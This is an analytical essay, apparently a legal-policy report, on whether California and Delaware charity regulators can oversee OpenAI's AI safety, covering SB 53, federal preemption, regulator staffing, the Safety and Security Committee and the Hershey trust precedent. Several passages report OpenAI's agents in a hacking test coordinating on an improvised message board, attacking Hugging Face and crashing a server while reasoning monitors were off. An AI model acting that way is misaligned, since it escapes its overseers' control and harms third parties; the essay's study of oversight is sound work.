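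OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had put Astra in that framework's highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project objected that the older framework doesn't cover loss of control. The Hugging Face attack made that omission conspicuous.

OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, which would help it answer the charge that it ignored its framework. But large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, so private tiers might not be enough. The case looks fairly easy to investigate, because a court could compare the framework with the published reports without having to decide whether Astra was safe.

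The penalty is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing category separately, for a total of 12 violations. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described another limit of the law, saying that companies choose their own rules and their only obligation is to "follow through."

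Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to section 22757.15 as published by Public.Law. The caption of the California Attorney General's November complaint doesn't cite SB 53, but the law could still be relevant to the case because a violation of another law can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Whether charity law would survive federal preemption

Under preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress could therefore override SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them with anything as strict. If it did, the October 2025 agreements would matter much more.

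In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state AI regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act about a week later. The Great American AI Act, a more recent federal bill, would preempt state AI laws.

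OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was "essential." Public Citizen contrasted that testimony with the company's later request for federal preemption of state rules, including any from California and Delaware. In September 2026, Altman called for federal regulation again, according to Forlini.

A federal law aimed at state AI rules would clearly threaten SB 53, which applies only to AI developers. The threat to charity law is less clear, because charity law applies equally to museums, food banks and OpenAI. The House's 2025 text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable systems, and courts have often presumed that Congress doesn't mean to displace state law in fields the states traditionally govern, which include the supervision of charities. The consulting firm Tech Jack Solutions similarly argues that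 consumer protection laws, which are decades older than modern AI, may fall outside the Great American AI Act.

That argument is reasonable, but Congress can override even a general state law. In the 1980s, attorneys general tried to use consumer protection laws against misleading advertisements for air fares. The US Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), because Congress had displaced any state law "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services, even one that applied to every business. An equally broad federal law on AI could block California's consumer case against OpenAI and perhaps some charity cases too.

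The memorandum might do better because it is an agreement. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer program sued after the airline reduced the value of miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court rejected their consumer-fraud claims but allowed them to sue for breach of contract, reasoning that the airline had made the promise itself. California could make the same argument about OpenAI's promise to keep a safety committee. OpenAI could reply that the state effectively imposed the promise by threatening a lawsuit.

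The outcome would probably also depend on what the state asked for. An attorney general who asked OpenAI to hold a meeting it had promised would be enforcing an ordinary agreement. Using the Foundation's charitable purpose to demand a particular cybersecurity test would be much closer to regulating AI, and a court might treat it that way.

### The case against the gap argument

One objection is that the gap was narrower than advocates suggested. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) describes state attorneys general as the country's leading enforcers on AI, using consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. Texas was already using its consumer law in 2024 to investigate a health care company's claims about its AI product. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, had opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023.

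Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) came out 12 days before the date of the memorandum. The law firm described California as the lead regulator because the state had enacted more than a dozen AI laws, including SB 53. On this view, California was becoming an AI regulator in the ordinary way, by passing statutes.

OpenAI was always subject to the law, so this objection is partly right. But the Texas case concerned a company's claims about its product, and a state can't easily use false advertising law to decide who should control an AI developer. In 2025 charity law let Bonta and Jennings object to a change in control before it happened, a power that neither consumer law nor SB 53 would have given them.

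A harder objection is that charity law may have filled the gap with something that doesn't work. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examined corporate structures meant to put the public interest ahead of profit, including OpenAI's capped-profit structure. He argued that such a structure deserves policymakers' support only if it changes a company's decisions, and only if it doesn't drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. He doubted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures passed either test.

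Weiss's main reason is that formal control is only part of the power over a startup. People who supply its money, computing power or expertise can pressure directors who have no financial stake. Even directors who care only about the public might give in to keep the company from collapsing. He also argued that directors of ordinary corporations already have wide freedom to put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value.

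In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the business, more than the Foundation has now. Its board fired Altman that month, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. But Microsoft said it would hire him, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Hedley, who appeared on the same podcast as Weiss, answered that a charity's directors have an enforceable duty, not just permission, to put the mission first. This legal difference is real, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's employees from leaving in 2023. It probably matters more in a smaller dispute, such as whether to delay a model for a month, when nobody is threatening to destroy the company. Kolter's testimony that his committee twice requested a delay fits this view, although a cautious board at an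 ordinary company could have made the same requests.

Less evidence supports McDonnell and Rozenshtein's fear of a false sense of security. California enacted SB 53 while its attorney general was still negotiating with OpenAI, and New York enacted the RAISE Act after the deal had closed. State legislators, at least, don't seem to have concluded that charity law had solved the problem.

### What the federal government did in 2026

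By December 2026 the federal government was much more involved in frontier AI than when the attorneys general signed their agreements, but it relied on voluntary commitments and on powers that Congress had not created for AI safety.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are legally binding, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that this amounted to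 licensing in practice.

The Commerce Department took an Anthropic model off the market, which neither Bonta nor Jennings can do to an OpenAI model under their agreements. Like the attorneys general, the department used a law written for other purposes. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the federal system works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). California's memorandum, by contrast, is public, although the contract behind it isn't.

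On September 29 OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding set of commitments to stronger internal oversight and independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a draft before the companies' leaders met the president, according to Duball. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterward that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

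In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

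If a company misses these deadlines, the government can't sue it for breaking the accord. But if the company misled the public about its safety practices, the FTC might be able to act against it for deceptive business practices. The agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), and the companies are legally required to respond. However, the FTC, like California in its lawsuit, has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively, because no federal statute sets a safety standard for frontier models.

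These federal measures reach developers that no charity controls, which is a large advantage over the October 2025 agreements, but they may not last as long. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and a later president could abandon the accord just as quickly. California's memorandum, by contrast, continues until both sides agree in writing to end it.

Federal law doesn't require an AI developer to have directors with the power to halt an unsafe model. Fan and Nguyen, in an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. For now, OpenAI has to keep its committee because of promises it made to two charity regulators, while most of its competitors can decide whether to have one.

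## Whether charity regulators have the expertise and staff to judge AI safety

Charity regulators are responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises to California and Delaware. In most states, these regulators are few and spend much of their time on dishonest fundraising. They may be able to tell whether OpenAI held a meeting or appointed a director, but it is much less clear that they can judge whether its safety committee is doing good work.

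### How many people supervise charities

The best figures come from *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), a study by the Urban Institute, a research organization, and Columbia Law School. Lott, Boris and colleagues studied the laws of 56 US states and territories, surveyed the 61 offices that oversee charities there, and interviewed officials in 39 of them. They collected data in 2013 and 2014, and 92% of the offices answered the survey.

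They counted about 355 charity regulators in the whole country, including accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers. Most offices were tiny:

| Full-time-equivalent staff for charities | Attorney general's offices | States and territories, all agencies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 16 (39%) | 15 (31%) |
| 1 to 2.9 | 9 (22%) | 10 (21%) |
| 3 to 4.9 | 6 (15%) | 7 (15%) |
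| 5 to 9.9 | 3 (7%) | 7 (15%) |
| 10 or more | 7 (17%) | 9 (19%) |

In the smallest offices, one person oversees charities part-time and may also handle consumer cases. Lott and colleagues thought such low staffing made it hard for an office to develop expertise even in charity law. About 55% of the offices trained their staff in technology, but the training covered skills such as using databases and social media. Asked about their most common enforcement work, 62% of officials mentioned fundraising abuses and 36% mentioned governance, the category closest to the OpenAI case.

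These figures are more than a decade old, but things don't seem to have improved much. Ten charity officials wrote in Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), *Charitable Oversight*, that the resources states give to oversight "largely remain static," although more than 300,000 new charities gained tax-exempt status from 2020 through 2023. "Sometimes less is just less," they added. Officials have an interest in asking for bigger budgets, of course. But the Urban Institute also found, in a further analysis of the survey, that offices with more staff tended to do a wider range of enforcement work. The data didn't measure how much enforcement each office did or how strong it was, as the institute acknowledged in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*

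A national average is weak evidence about California and Delaware. Lott and colleagues promised the offices anonymity, so their report doesn't give separate figures for either state. Axios described California's charities bureau as active. Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the OpenAI talks for the state, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A spokesperson for Jennings told the newspaper that Delaware doesn't often intervene in this way, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

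### What expertise the states bought

Jennings made up for some of this by hiring the investment bank Moelis & Company and the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. The Delaware Department of Justice doesn't mention an AI specialist in its account of the review. California's memorandum refers to Bonta's "advisors" without naming them or describing what they did.

Bankers and corporate lawyers were a sensible choice for much of the work, because both states had to decide whether the nonprofit was getting a fair share of the business. An AI researcher would have been little help with that. But the states were also negotiating about safety, and a specialist might have asked for things a lawyer wouldn't think of, such as a list of every time OpenAI lost control of an agent during testing. The need for such a list is easier to see after the attack on Hugging Face, but AI researchers were already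 worried about such accidents in 2025.

The states also relied heavily on OpenAI's account of itself. The California Attorney General could try to reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him, but someone would first have to notice that a statement was false, which may take an expert if the claim is technical.

Paragraph 20 of the memorandum lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. If another company wanted to take control of the PBC, for example, Bonta could choose his own experts, including an AI specialist to study the buyer's safety record. The Foundation would have to pay their reasonable costs and the state's administrative costs. If OpenAI instead planned to release a model that could hack into banks, no notice would be due, and Bonta would have to pay the same specialist from his own budget. Not for Private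 Gain also interprets the clause as covering only transactions that require notice.

The memorandum does not stop California from hiring AI experts at its own expense. Getting them access to a model would be harder, because the memorandum promises access to the Foundation and not to the state.

### Can the states just check the committee?

An attorney general doesn't have to judge AI models. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee for that, and the state only needs to find out whether the committee is competent, independent and doing its job. Charity regulators already supervise hospitals this way. They can tell that a hospital's board ignored warnings about a surgeon without knowing how to perform surgery themselves.

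OpenAI's Astra model shows the limits of this approach for regulators. By September 2026, OpenAI had designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the document didn't yet describe the safeguards such a model would need. The campaign Not for Private Gain pointed out that month that OpenAI still hadn't done so, although it had promised an update in August. OpenAI was instead using measures such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, which the campaign described as improvised.

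A charity lawyer could spot the missing update by reading two documents, then ask whether the committee had noticed it and what standard the committee had used instead. But if the committee answered that the new safeguards were good enough, the lawyer couldn't tell a careful answer from a bad one. Checking the committee therefore reduces the expertise a state needs, but the state still needs some. This approach also works only if the committee has what it needs to judge the models itself.

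### What the committee has to work with

The committee has relevant expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone used to run the National Security Agency. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years.

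Time and staff are more of a problem. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in November 2025 Not for Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect them to oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own. It wanted the committee to have full-time staff and consultants. Ten months later, the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to help oversee the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and it still had no chief executive.

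OpenAI has not really answered this criticism. The closest it has come is Bret Taylor's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it didn't. He said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety," while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." The question was about research, so his answer doesn't prove that the committee has no help. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a charity whose most important power over the business is a veto on safety. The OpenAI Foundation's home page gives a similar impression, presenting its work as three priority programs, including one on curing diseases.

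The committee could probably get more help if it asked, because paragraph 13 of the memorandum entitles the Foundation to staff and technology from the PBC. But the memorandum doesn't explicitly require the Foundation to give the committee its own staff, so *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in claiming that it requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. OpenAI hasn't published the agreement that sets out the details, so outsiders can't tell what the committee has requested. Employees borrowed from the PBC would also be in an awkward position, since they might have to criticize the managers who decide their promotions.

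### Who tells the committee what is going on

Without its own staff, the committee depends on the company for most of what it knows. Kolter has the right to see the safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but this doesn't help if management doesn't know about a problem or doesn't tell the directors.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the second possibility is the more worrying. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company's monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. If Kolter had asked in early July whether everything was under control, a manager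 might well have said yes in good faith.

Employees could warn the committee directly, but they may now be less willing to. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, but a committee that relies on staff to raise problems should find out whether they are right, preferably by sending someone who doesn't report to the PBC's management.

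OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and *OpenAI Report Card* makes the same claim. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An attorney general could settle the question fairly easily by asking OpenAI for the team's staff lists from before and after July.

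Some evidence suggests that the committee is coping. Kolter testified that it had met no pushback when it used its authority to delay models. If so, it does not simply approve whatever management sends it. OpenAI also said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked in September for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents, according to a Ukrainian version of the story on Internetua. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents either. The attorneys general may know more from their private meetings.

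### Borrowing experts

Another reply is that prosecutors regularly deal with technical subjects. They bring cases about defective drugs, bridge collapses and accounting fraud without being chemists, engineers or accountants. They hire experts, the other side hires its own, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe.

Suitable experts exist for AI too. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Smaller states could share the cost of such work. Atkins and colleagues describe charity officials as a close network who trade advice and work together on large cases, though they mostly know about misused donations.

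This reply is convincing for lawsuits. Once something has gone wrong, a lawyer can give an expert a specific question, such as whether OpenAI could have contained its agents with ordinary precautions. Supervision is harder because nobody has yet identified the question to ask. When a company mentions at a quarterly meeting that it has changed how it monitors its models, someone working for the state has to recognize that the change might matter.

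California's attorney general won large penalties from Volkswagen for cheating on diesel emissions tests, but technical experts, not lawyers, discovered the cheating. University researchers noticed that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and engineers at the California Air Resources Board, a state regulator, pursued the discrepancy until Volkswagen confessed. Bonta's charity lawyers have no comparable team of engineers to call on for AI.

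Experts also need evidence. Even a leading AI researcher couldn't say much about the safety of OpenAI's tests from the thin response that California says it got to its subpoenas. Staff turnover between cases may be a smaller problem. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for California, isn't among the eight lawyers listed under Bonta's name on the November 2026 complaint, though they could still have consulted her.

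### Making OpenAI pay

Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor, studied nonprofit hospitals that merged with for-profit ones and concluded that such combinations need oversight. She told Axios in May 2025 that this oversight "should be funded by the entity, because the entity has all the money."

Paragraph 20 already does this for major transactions, so extending it to safety would not be a radical change. It also wouldn't cost much by OpenAI's standards. Ten specialists at $1 million each, a generous estimate that includes their equipment, would cost $10 million a year. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, at least a hundred times as much.

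The usual worry is that regulators go easy on whoever pays them. Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, and critics have long complained that this makes the agency too eager to please the companies. The risk would be smaller if OpenAI had to pay a fixed amount each year and had no say in whom the state hired. Under paragraph 20 the Foundation pays, but it would be better to charge the PBC, because the Foundation's money is supposed to go to charity.

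A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI would have to agree to pay, since the memorandum doesn't let California add new fees on its own. Bonta could ask for the money in settling his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Horwitz's proposal also wouldn't by itself give the state's team access to OpenAI's models. Without that access, even a well-paid team would have to rely mostly on public material such as blog posts.

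### The least that would be enough

Two or three technical staff, perhaps shared between California and Delaware, could read test reports, prepare questions for the quarterly meetings and tell the lawyers when a problem needed an outside specialist. They would need to see the committee's minutes, the test results it relied on and a full list of incidents, including those inside the company. For the few most dangerous models, the states would also need money for independent tests and a right of access for the testers, but not a laboratory of their own.

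The committee should have at least a few full-time staff who answer to its chair and are allowed to examine models and talk to any employee. This is probably the easiest improvement, because paragraph 13 already lets the Foundation demand people and resources from the PBC. An attorney general could check whether the Foundation has done so by asking at the next quarterly meeting how many people work full-time for the committee.

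## Whether charity regulators have the authority to set AI safety policy

Even a well-staffed charity regulator might be the wrong body to make AI policy. Critics can object that no legislature gave the attorneys general this job, that officials from two states don't represent everyone the technology affects, and that a private negotiation is a poor way to make rules.

### No legislature asked them to

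California's elected branches have twice decided against giving the attorney general more power over frontier AI, first when the governor vetoed SB 1047 and again when the legislature removed a provision of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general update key definitions. An attorney general who gained similar powers by threatening a charity lawsuit would bypass both decisions.

The usual argument for this authority is that attorneys general have protected charities' purposes for centuries, and OpenAI's charitable purpose happens to concern AI. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) traces the role to English courts, which began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century. The US Supreme Court held in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* (1844) that American courts could enforce such trusts even without a state statute. States began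 passing laws on registration and reporting only in 1943. Attorneys general have therefore never needed a separate law for each subject a charity might take up, and can protect the purpose of a cancer charity without a statute on cancer research.

This is a good answer, but the same tradition also limits what charity regulators can do. Carlson and Calder, both former assistant attorneys general, quote the charity law scholar Marion Fremont-Smith, who wrote in 1965 that the duty to supervise a charity does not include "a right to regulate" or to direct its daily affairs.

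Courts have drawn a similar line, according to *Whose Public?* (Brody, 2004), a study of how states enforce charity law. In *Estate of Horton* (1970), a California appeals court found no authority for treating the attorney general as "a super administrator of charities." He could go to court over a charity's contract if it involved fraud, collusion or an abuse of trust, but he had no right to take part in making it. In *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld* (1980), New York's attorney general sued several companies to make them pay overdue dividends on shares that charities owned. The state's highest court held that he couldn't sue the companies on the charities' behalf, although he could sue the people running the charities if they had breached their duties. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Delaware, but it suggests that an attorney general who wants to use charity law against OpenAI's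 business should go through the Foundation's directors.

Most of the safety terms in the California Attorney General's memorandum stay within this limit. The nonprofit's own board set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and the committee's approval right over the PBC is supposed to be "consistent with current practice." Bonta mostly preserved an arrangement the charity had already chosen. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions also keeps part of a duty that used to apply to the whole business.

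If an attorney general demanded a particular cybersecurity test, or set a risk score above which OpenAI could not release a model, the state would be choosing a safety standard for the charity instead of making its directors pursue its purpose. OpenAI could agree to such a standard, but a court might well refuse to impose one under charity law. The attorneys general therefore had solid authority for most of what they did in 2025, but their authority to set technical rules would be doubtful.

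### Two states and a mission for all of humanity

Brody mainly argues that a charity serves the beneficiaries chosen by its founders, funders and directors, who may not be the attorney general's constituents. The two groups largely overlap for a local hospital. But OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and only about one person in 200 lives in California or Delaware. Brody points out that when attorneys general favor their own states, no state regulator has an interest in protecting the beneficiaries of a national or international charity.

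California's memorandum gives her critique some support. It opens with nine recitals, the introductory statements that give an agreement's background, and none of them mentions safety. Six concern OpenAI's ties to California or its benefits to the state, including "thousands of jobs" and more than a billion dollars a year in economic impact. One promises that the PBC will keep hiring in California, expand its offices there and "generate material local and state tax revenue."

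Under the first numbered commitment, the Foundation and the PBC will both have their headquarters in California, but this is subject to the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors honestly concluded that the mission required a move, they could probably leave the state after giving it the required 21 days' notice.

This commitment has a respectable reason, since a move to Texas could weaken California's legal claim to supervise OpenAI as a charity. But that doesn't explain the recitals about hiring and taxes, which don't help a beneficiary in Nairobi. Bonta also described his aim partly in local terms, promising to watch over "the safety of all Californians," as CalMatters reported.

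Other attorneys general have made similar bargains. Brody describes how Oklahoma dropped a criminal case against the telecommunications company MCI after the company agreed to help prosecute its former executives and add 1,600 jobs in the state. In Illinois, the Terra Foundation for the Arts stopped exploring a move to Washington, D.C., after the attorney general took action.

Local loyalty may do less damage when the subject is safety. If one of OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked hospitals, Californians would have as much to fear as anyone else, so an attorney general who protected them would usually protect other people too. Their interests conflict when safety costs the state money. CalMatters noted that OpenAI had helped drive an AI boom that was producing a surge in state tax revenue, and a long delay to a model could put some of that revenue at risk. Bonta's decision to sue OpenAI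 in November 2026 is good evidence that the promise of jobs didn't make the company immune. It's harder to know whether he would have asked for stricter terms in 2025 if OpenAI had been based somewhere else.

### The Hershey case

In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, used charity law to stop the sale of the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. The company's founder, Milton Hershey, had created a charitable trust to pay for a boarding school for needy children. The trust controlled more than three-quarters of the company's shareholder votes and kept much of its wealth in company stock. The trustees' investment adviser later testified that this concentration made the trust's portfolio twice as risky as a typical college's.

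In December 2001, Fisher's office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling interest. Hershey residents feared that a buyer would close factories. Fisher was running for governor, and both he and his opponent opposed the sale. In August, Fisher went to court.

Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits from a charity when it achieves its purpose, in this case helping needy children, and not from the jobs that its investments support. Fisher's view had some basis in Pennsylvania law. *Charitable Trusts And Organizations And The Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* (2018) quotes a state court's view that the attorney general "represents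 a broader interest than that of the charity alone." But Fisher conceded that the trust's investments were imprudently concentrated, and argued only that the trustees didn't need to fix this right away.

A judge temporarily blocked the sale on September 4, mainly because of the likely job losses. On September 17 the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. Ten trustees later left the board. Fisher ran television ads claiming he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election.

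Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost of Fisher's intervention with an event study, which uses share prices to measure the effect of news. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They took the 100 trading days before the news and estimated how Hershey's daily return usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.
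2. For each day from July 25 to September 18, they used this relationship to calculate an expected return. The formula was a constant plus a coefficient multiplied by the market's return that day.
3. They subtracted the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that the general market can't explain.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
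|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The planned sale becomes public | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| September 4 | The judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Markets react to the trustees' decision | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

In a study of one company, chance could look like a real effect, so Klick and Sitkoff ran several checks. Some of Hershey's competitors also rose unusually on July 25, and allowing for this reduced Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%. They also compared the key dates with 600 randomly chosen days of Hershey's returns. The July 25 and September 18 results still stood out clearly. The September 4 result was weaker, with about a 9% probability of arising by chance.

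Klick and Sitkoff used the July figure to estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders $2.7 billion (range $2.4 billion to $3 billion), including about $850 million for the trust (range $760 million to $940 million). These estimates look somewhat too high, because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% rise to the company's value after the shares had jumped. Applying it to the value the day before gives about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and a little under $700 million for the trust, which is still a large loss for a charity that runs one school.

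The share price doesn't reflect the harm the sale would have done to Hershey's workers and neighbors. But Klick and Sitkoff point out that $850 million came to about $62,000 per employee. Even someone who thinks the town's interests should count might want a cheaper way to protect them, ideally one that doesn't use money meant for needy children. The protection wasn't permanent either, since the company announced layoffs in 2007.

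Klick and Sitkoff concluded that the problem lies in the political incentives of attorneys general, so giving them more money would not solve it. They tentatively favored other supervisors, such as the IRS, a new federal agency or donors with the right to sue. Letting donors sue looks less attractive after the OpenAI dispute, because the donor who sued, Elon Musk, was also a competitor.

### How much of the Hershey case applies to OpenAI

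In the Hershey case, Attorney General Fisher broadened the idea of a beneficiary to protect people the charity was not set up to help, at the expense of those it was set up to help. An attorney general who makes OpenAI safer has a better legal position and doesn't need to broaden the idea, because the public's safety is plausibly part of OpenAI's purpose.

An event study would also be a poor way to judge a safety measure. If an attorney general made OpenAI delay a dangerous model, the company might lose value because investors expected less revenue. The study would measure that loss but not the benefit to people who avoided a cyberattack because of the delay. A fall in the share price hurt the Hershey trust, which needed money for its school, but the OpenAI Foundation's purpose may sometimes require it to accept a fall in the value of its shares.

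The political incentives are similar, though. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California and Delaware, and those voters are more likely to notice a lost job than a slightly lower risk of an AI accident.

Suppose a safety-conscious lab in London came close to building AGI, and OpenAI's directors decided to honor their Charter by helping it. This could eliminate thousands of jobs in San Francisco and a good deal of tax revenue. California's attorney general ought to support the directors, because they would be putting the charity's purpose first. But he would face the same kind of pressure as Fisher, and opponents of the decision could quote the memorandum's recitals about jobs. The headquarters commitment's proviso about the mission would help the directors argue that they had never promised to put California first.

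### Making rules by private agreement

California agencies must follow a public procedure when they write regulations. The attorney general did not have to follow it for the memorandum, because a settlement with one company is not a general rule.

| | A California regulation | The October 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Anyone can comment on a published draft for at least 45 days | The parties negotiated in private; outsiders could send letters and petitions |
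| Reasons | The agency must answer objections in writing | The document gives no reasons for particular safety terms |
| Review | A state office checks it, and any interested person can challenge it in court | The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes that arise under it |
| Ending it | The agency repeats the procedure | Both parties must consent in writing |

Attorneys general have made national policy through settlements before. In 1998, 46 of them signed a $246 billion settlement with the major tobacco companies, which also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters to advertise. In 2002, New York's attorney general got the bank Merrill Lynch to pay $100 million and separate its research from its investment banking. According to Brody, critics complained that such matters belonged to federal agencies or state legislatures.

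The agreements with OpenAI are more modest because they bind only one company, but they also had less support from other states. Merrill Lynch insisted that its settlement be conditional on all 50 states agreeing to it, while OpenAI needed only California and Delaware to drop their objections.

Defenders of the agreements can reply that OpenAI consented, that the terms are public and that a court can hear disputes. OpenAI's consent answers any complaint that the states treated the company unfairly. It had excellent lawyers and could have gone to court, although its investors' deadlines made that unattractive. But OpenAI could not consent on behalf of everyone else. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which has more than 60 member organizations, had argued for over a year that OpenAI should transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to CalMatters. The memorandum doesn't include Bonta's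 reasons for deciding against this. An agency issuing a regulation would have had to answer the coalition in writing.

Settlements with charities have traditionally been confidential, so publishing the memorandum was an improvement, even though the contract behind it is still secret. The memorandum provides access to a court for disputes between the attorney general and OpenAI, so a Californian who thinks the safety terms are too weak probably couldn't ask the court to review them. Brody notes that private parties also rarely have the legal right to challenge an attorney general's overreach.

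A settlement can also give a state something that a court has refused. Banner Health, a nonprofit hospital system based in Arizona, sold nursing homes in North Dakota and wanted to spend the money in other states. North Dakota's attorney general sued to keep the money in the state, and in August 2003 a judge dismissed the case. The attorney general appealed, and that December Banner paid $1 million to settle. The settlement described the legal theories in the case as "novel and untested."

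New York's lawsuit against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a nonprofit that campaigns for gun rights, shows how a judge can restrain an attorney general. In 2020 the state's Democratic attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the NRA over alleged misuse of its money. Critics suspected a political motive, and Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, Foundations and State Attorneys General* raises the question of whether she took the right actions for the right reasons. The judge did not have to decide her motives to limit the case, and in 2022 rejected dissolution as excessive but allowed the rest of the suit to proceed.

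However, the Hershey case shows the risk of relying too much on judges. The trial judge accepted most of Fisher's argument about local jobs, and an appeals court upheld the order 4–1. Brody herself wants attorneys general and courts to try to settle with charities, because a settlement preserves charitable assets and lets directors make decisions in good faith. This argument is strong in OpenAI's case, since a long lawsuit in 2025 might have left the safety committee's future uncertain for years.

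Bonta could use a more open procedure if he settles the lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. He could publish a draft, allow a month for comments, explain in writing why he accepted the terms and ask the judge to enter them as a court order. OpenAI might prefer a quick deal before its planned stock market listing, but a month is a short delay for terms that could govern its safety testing for years.

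## Which other AI developers charity law could reach

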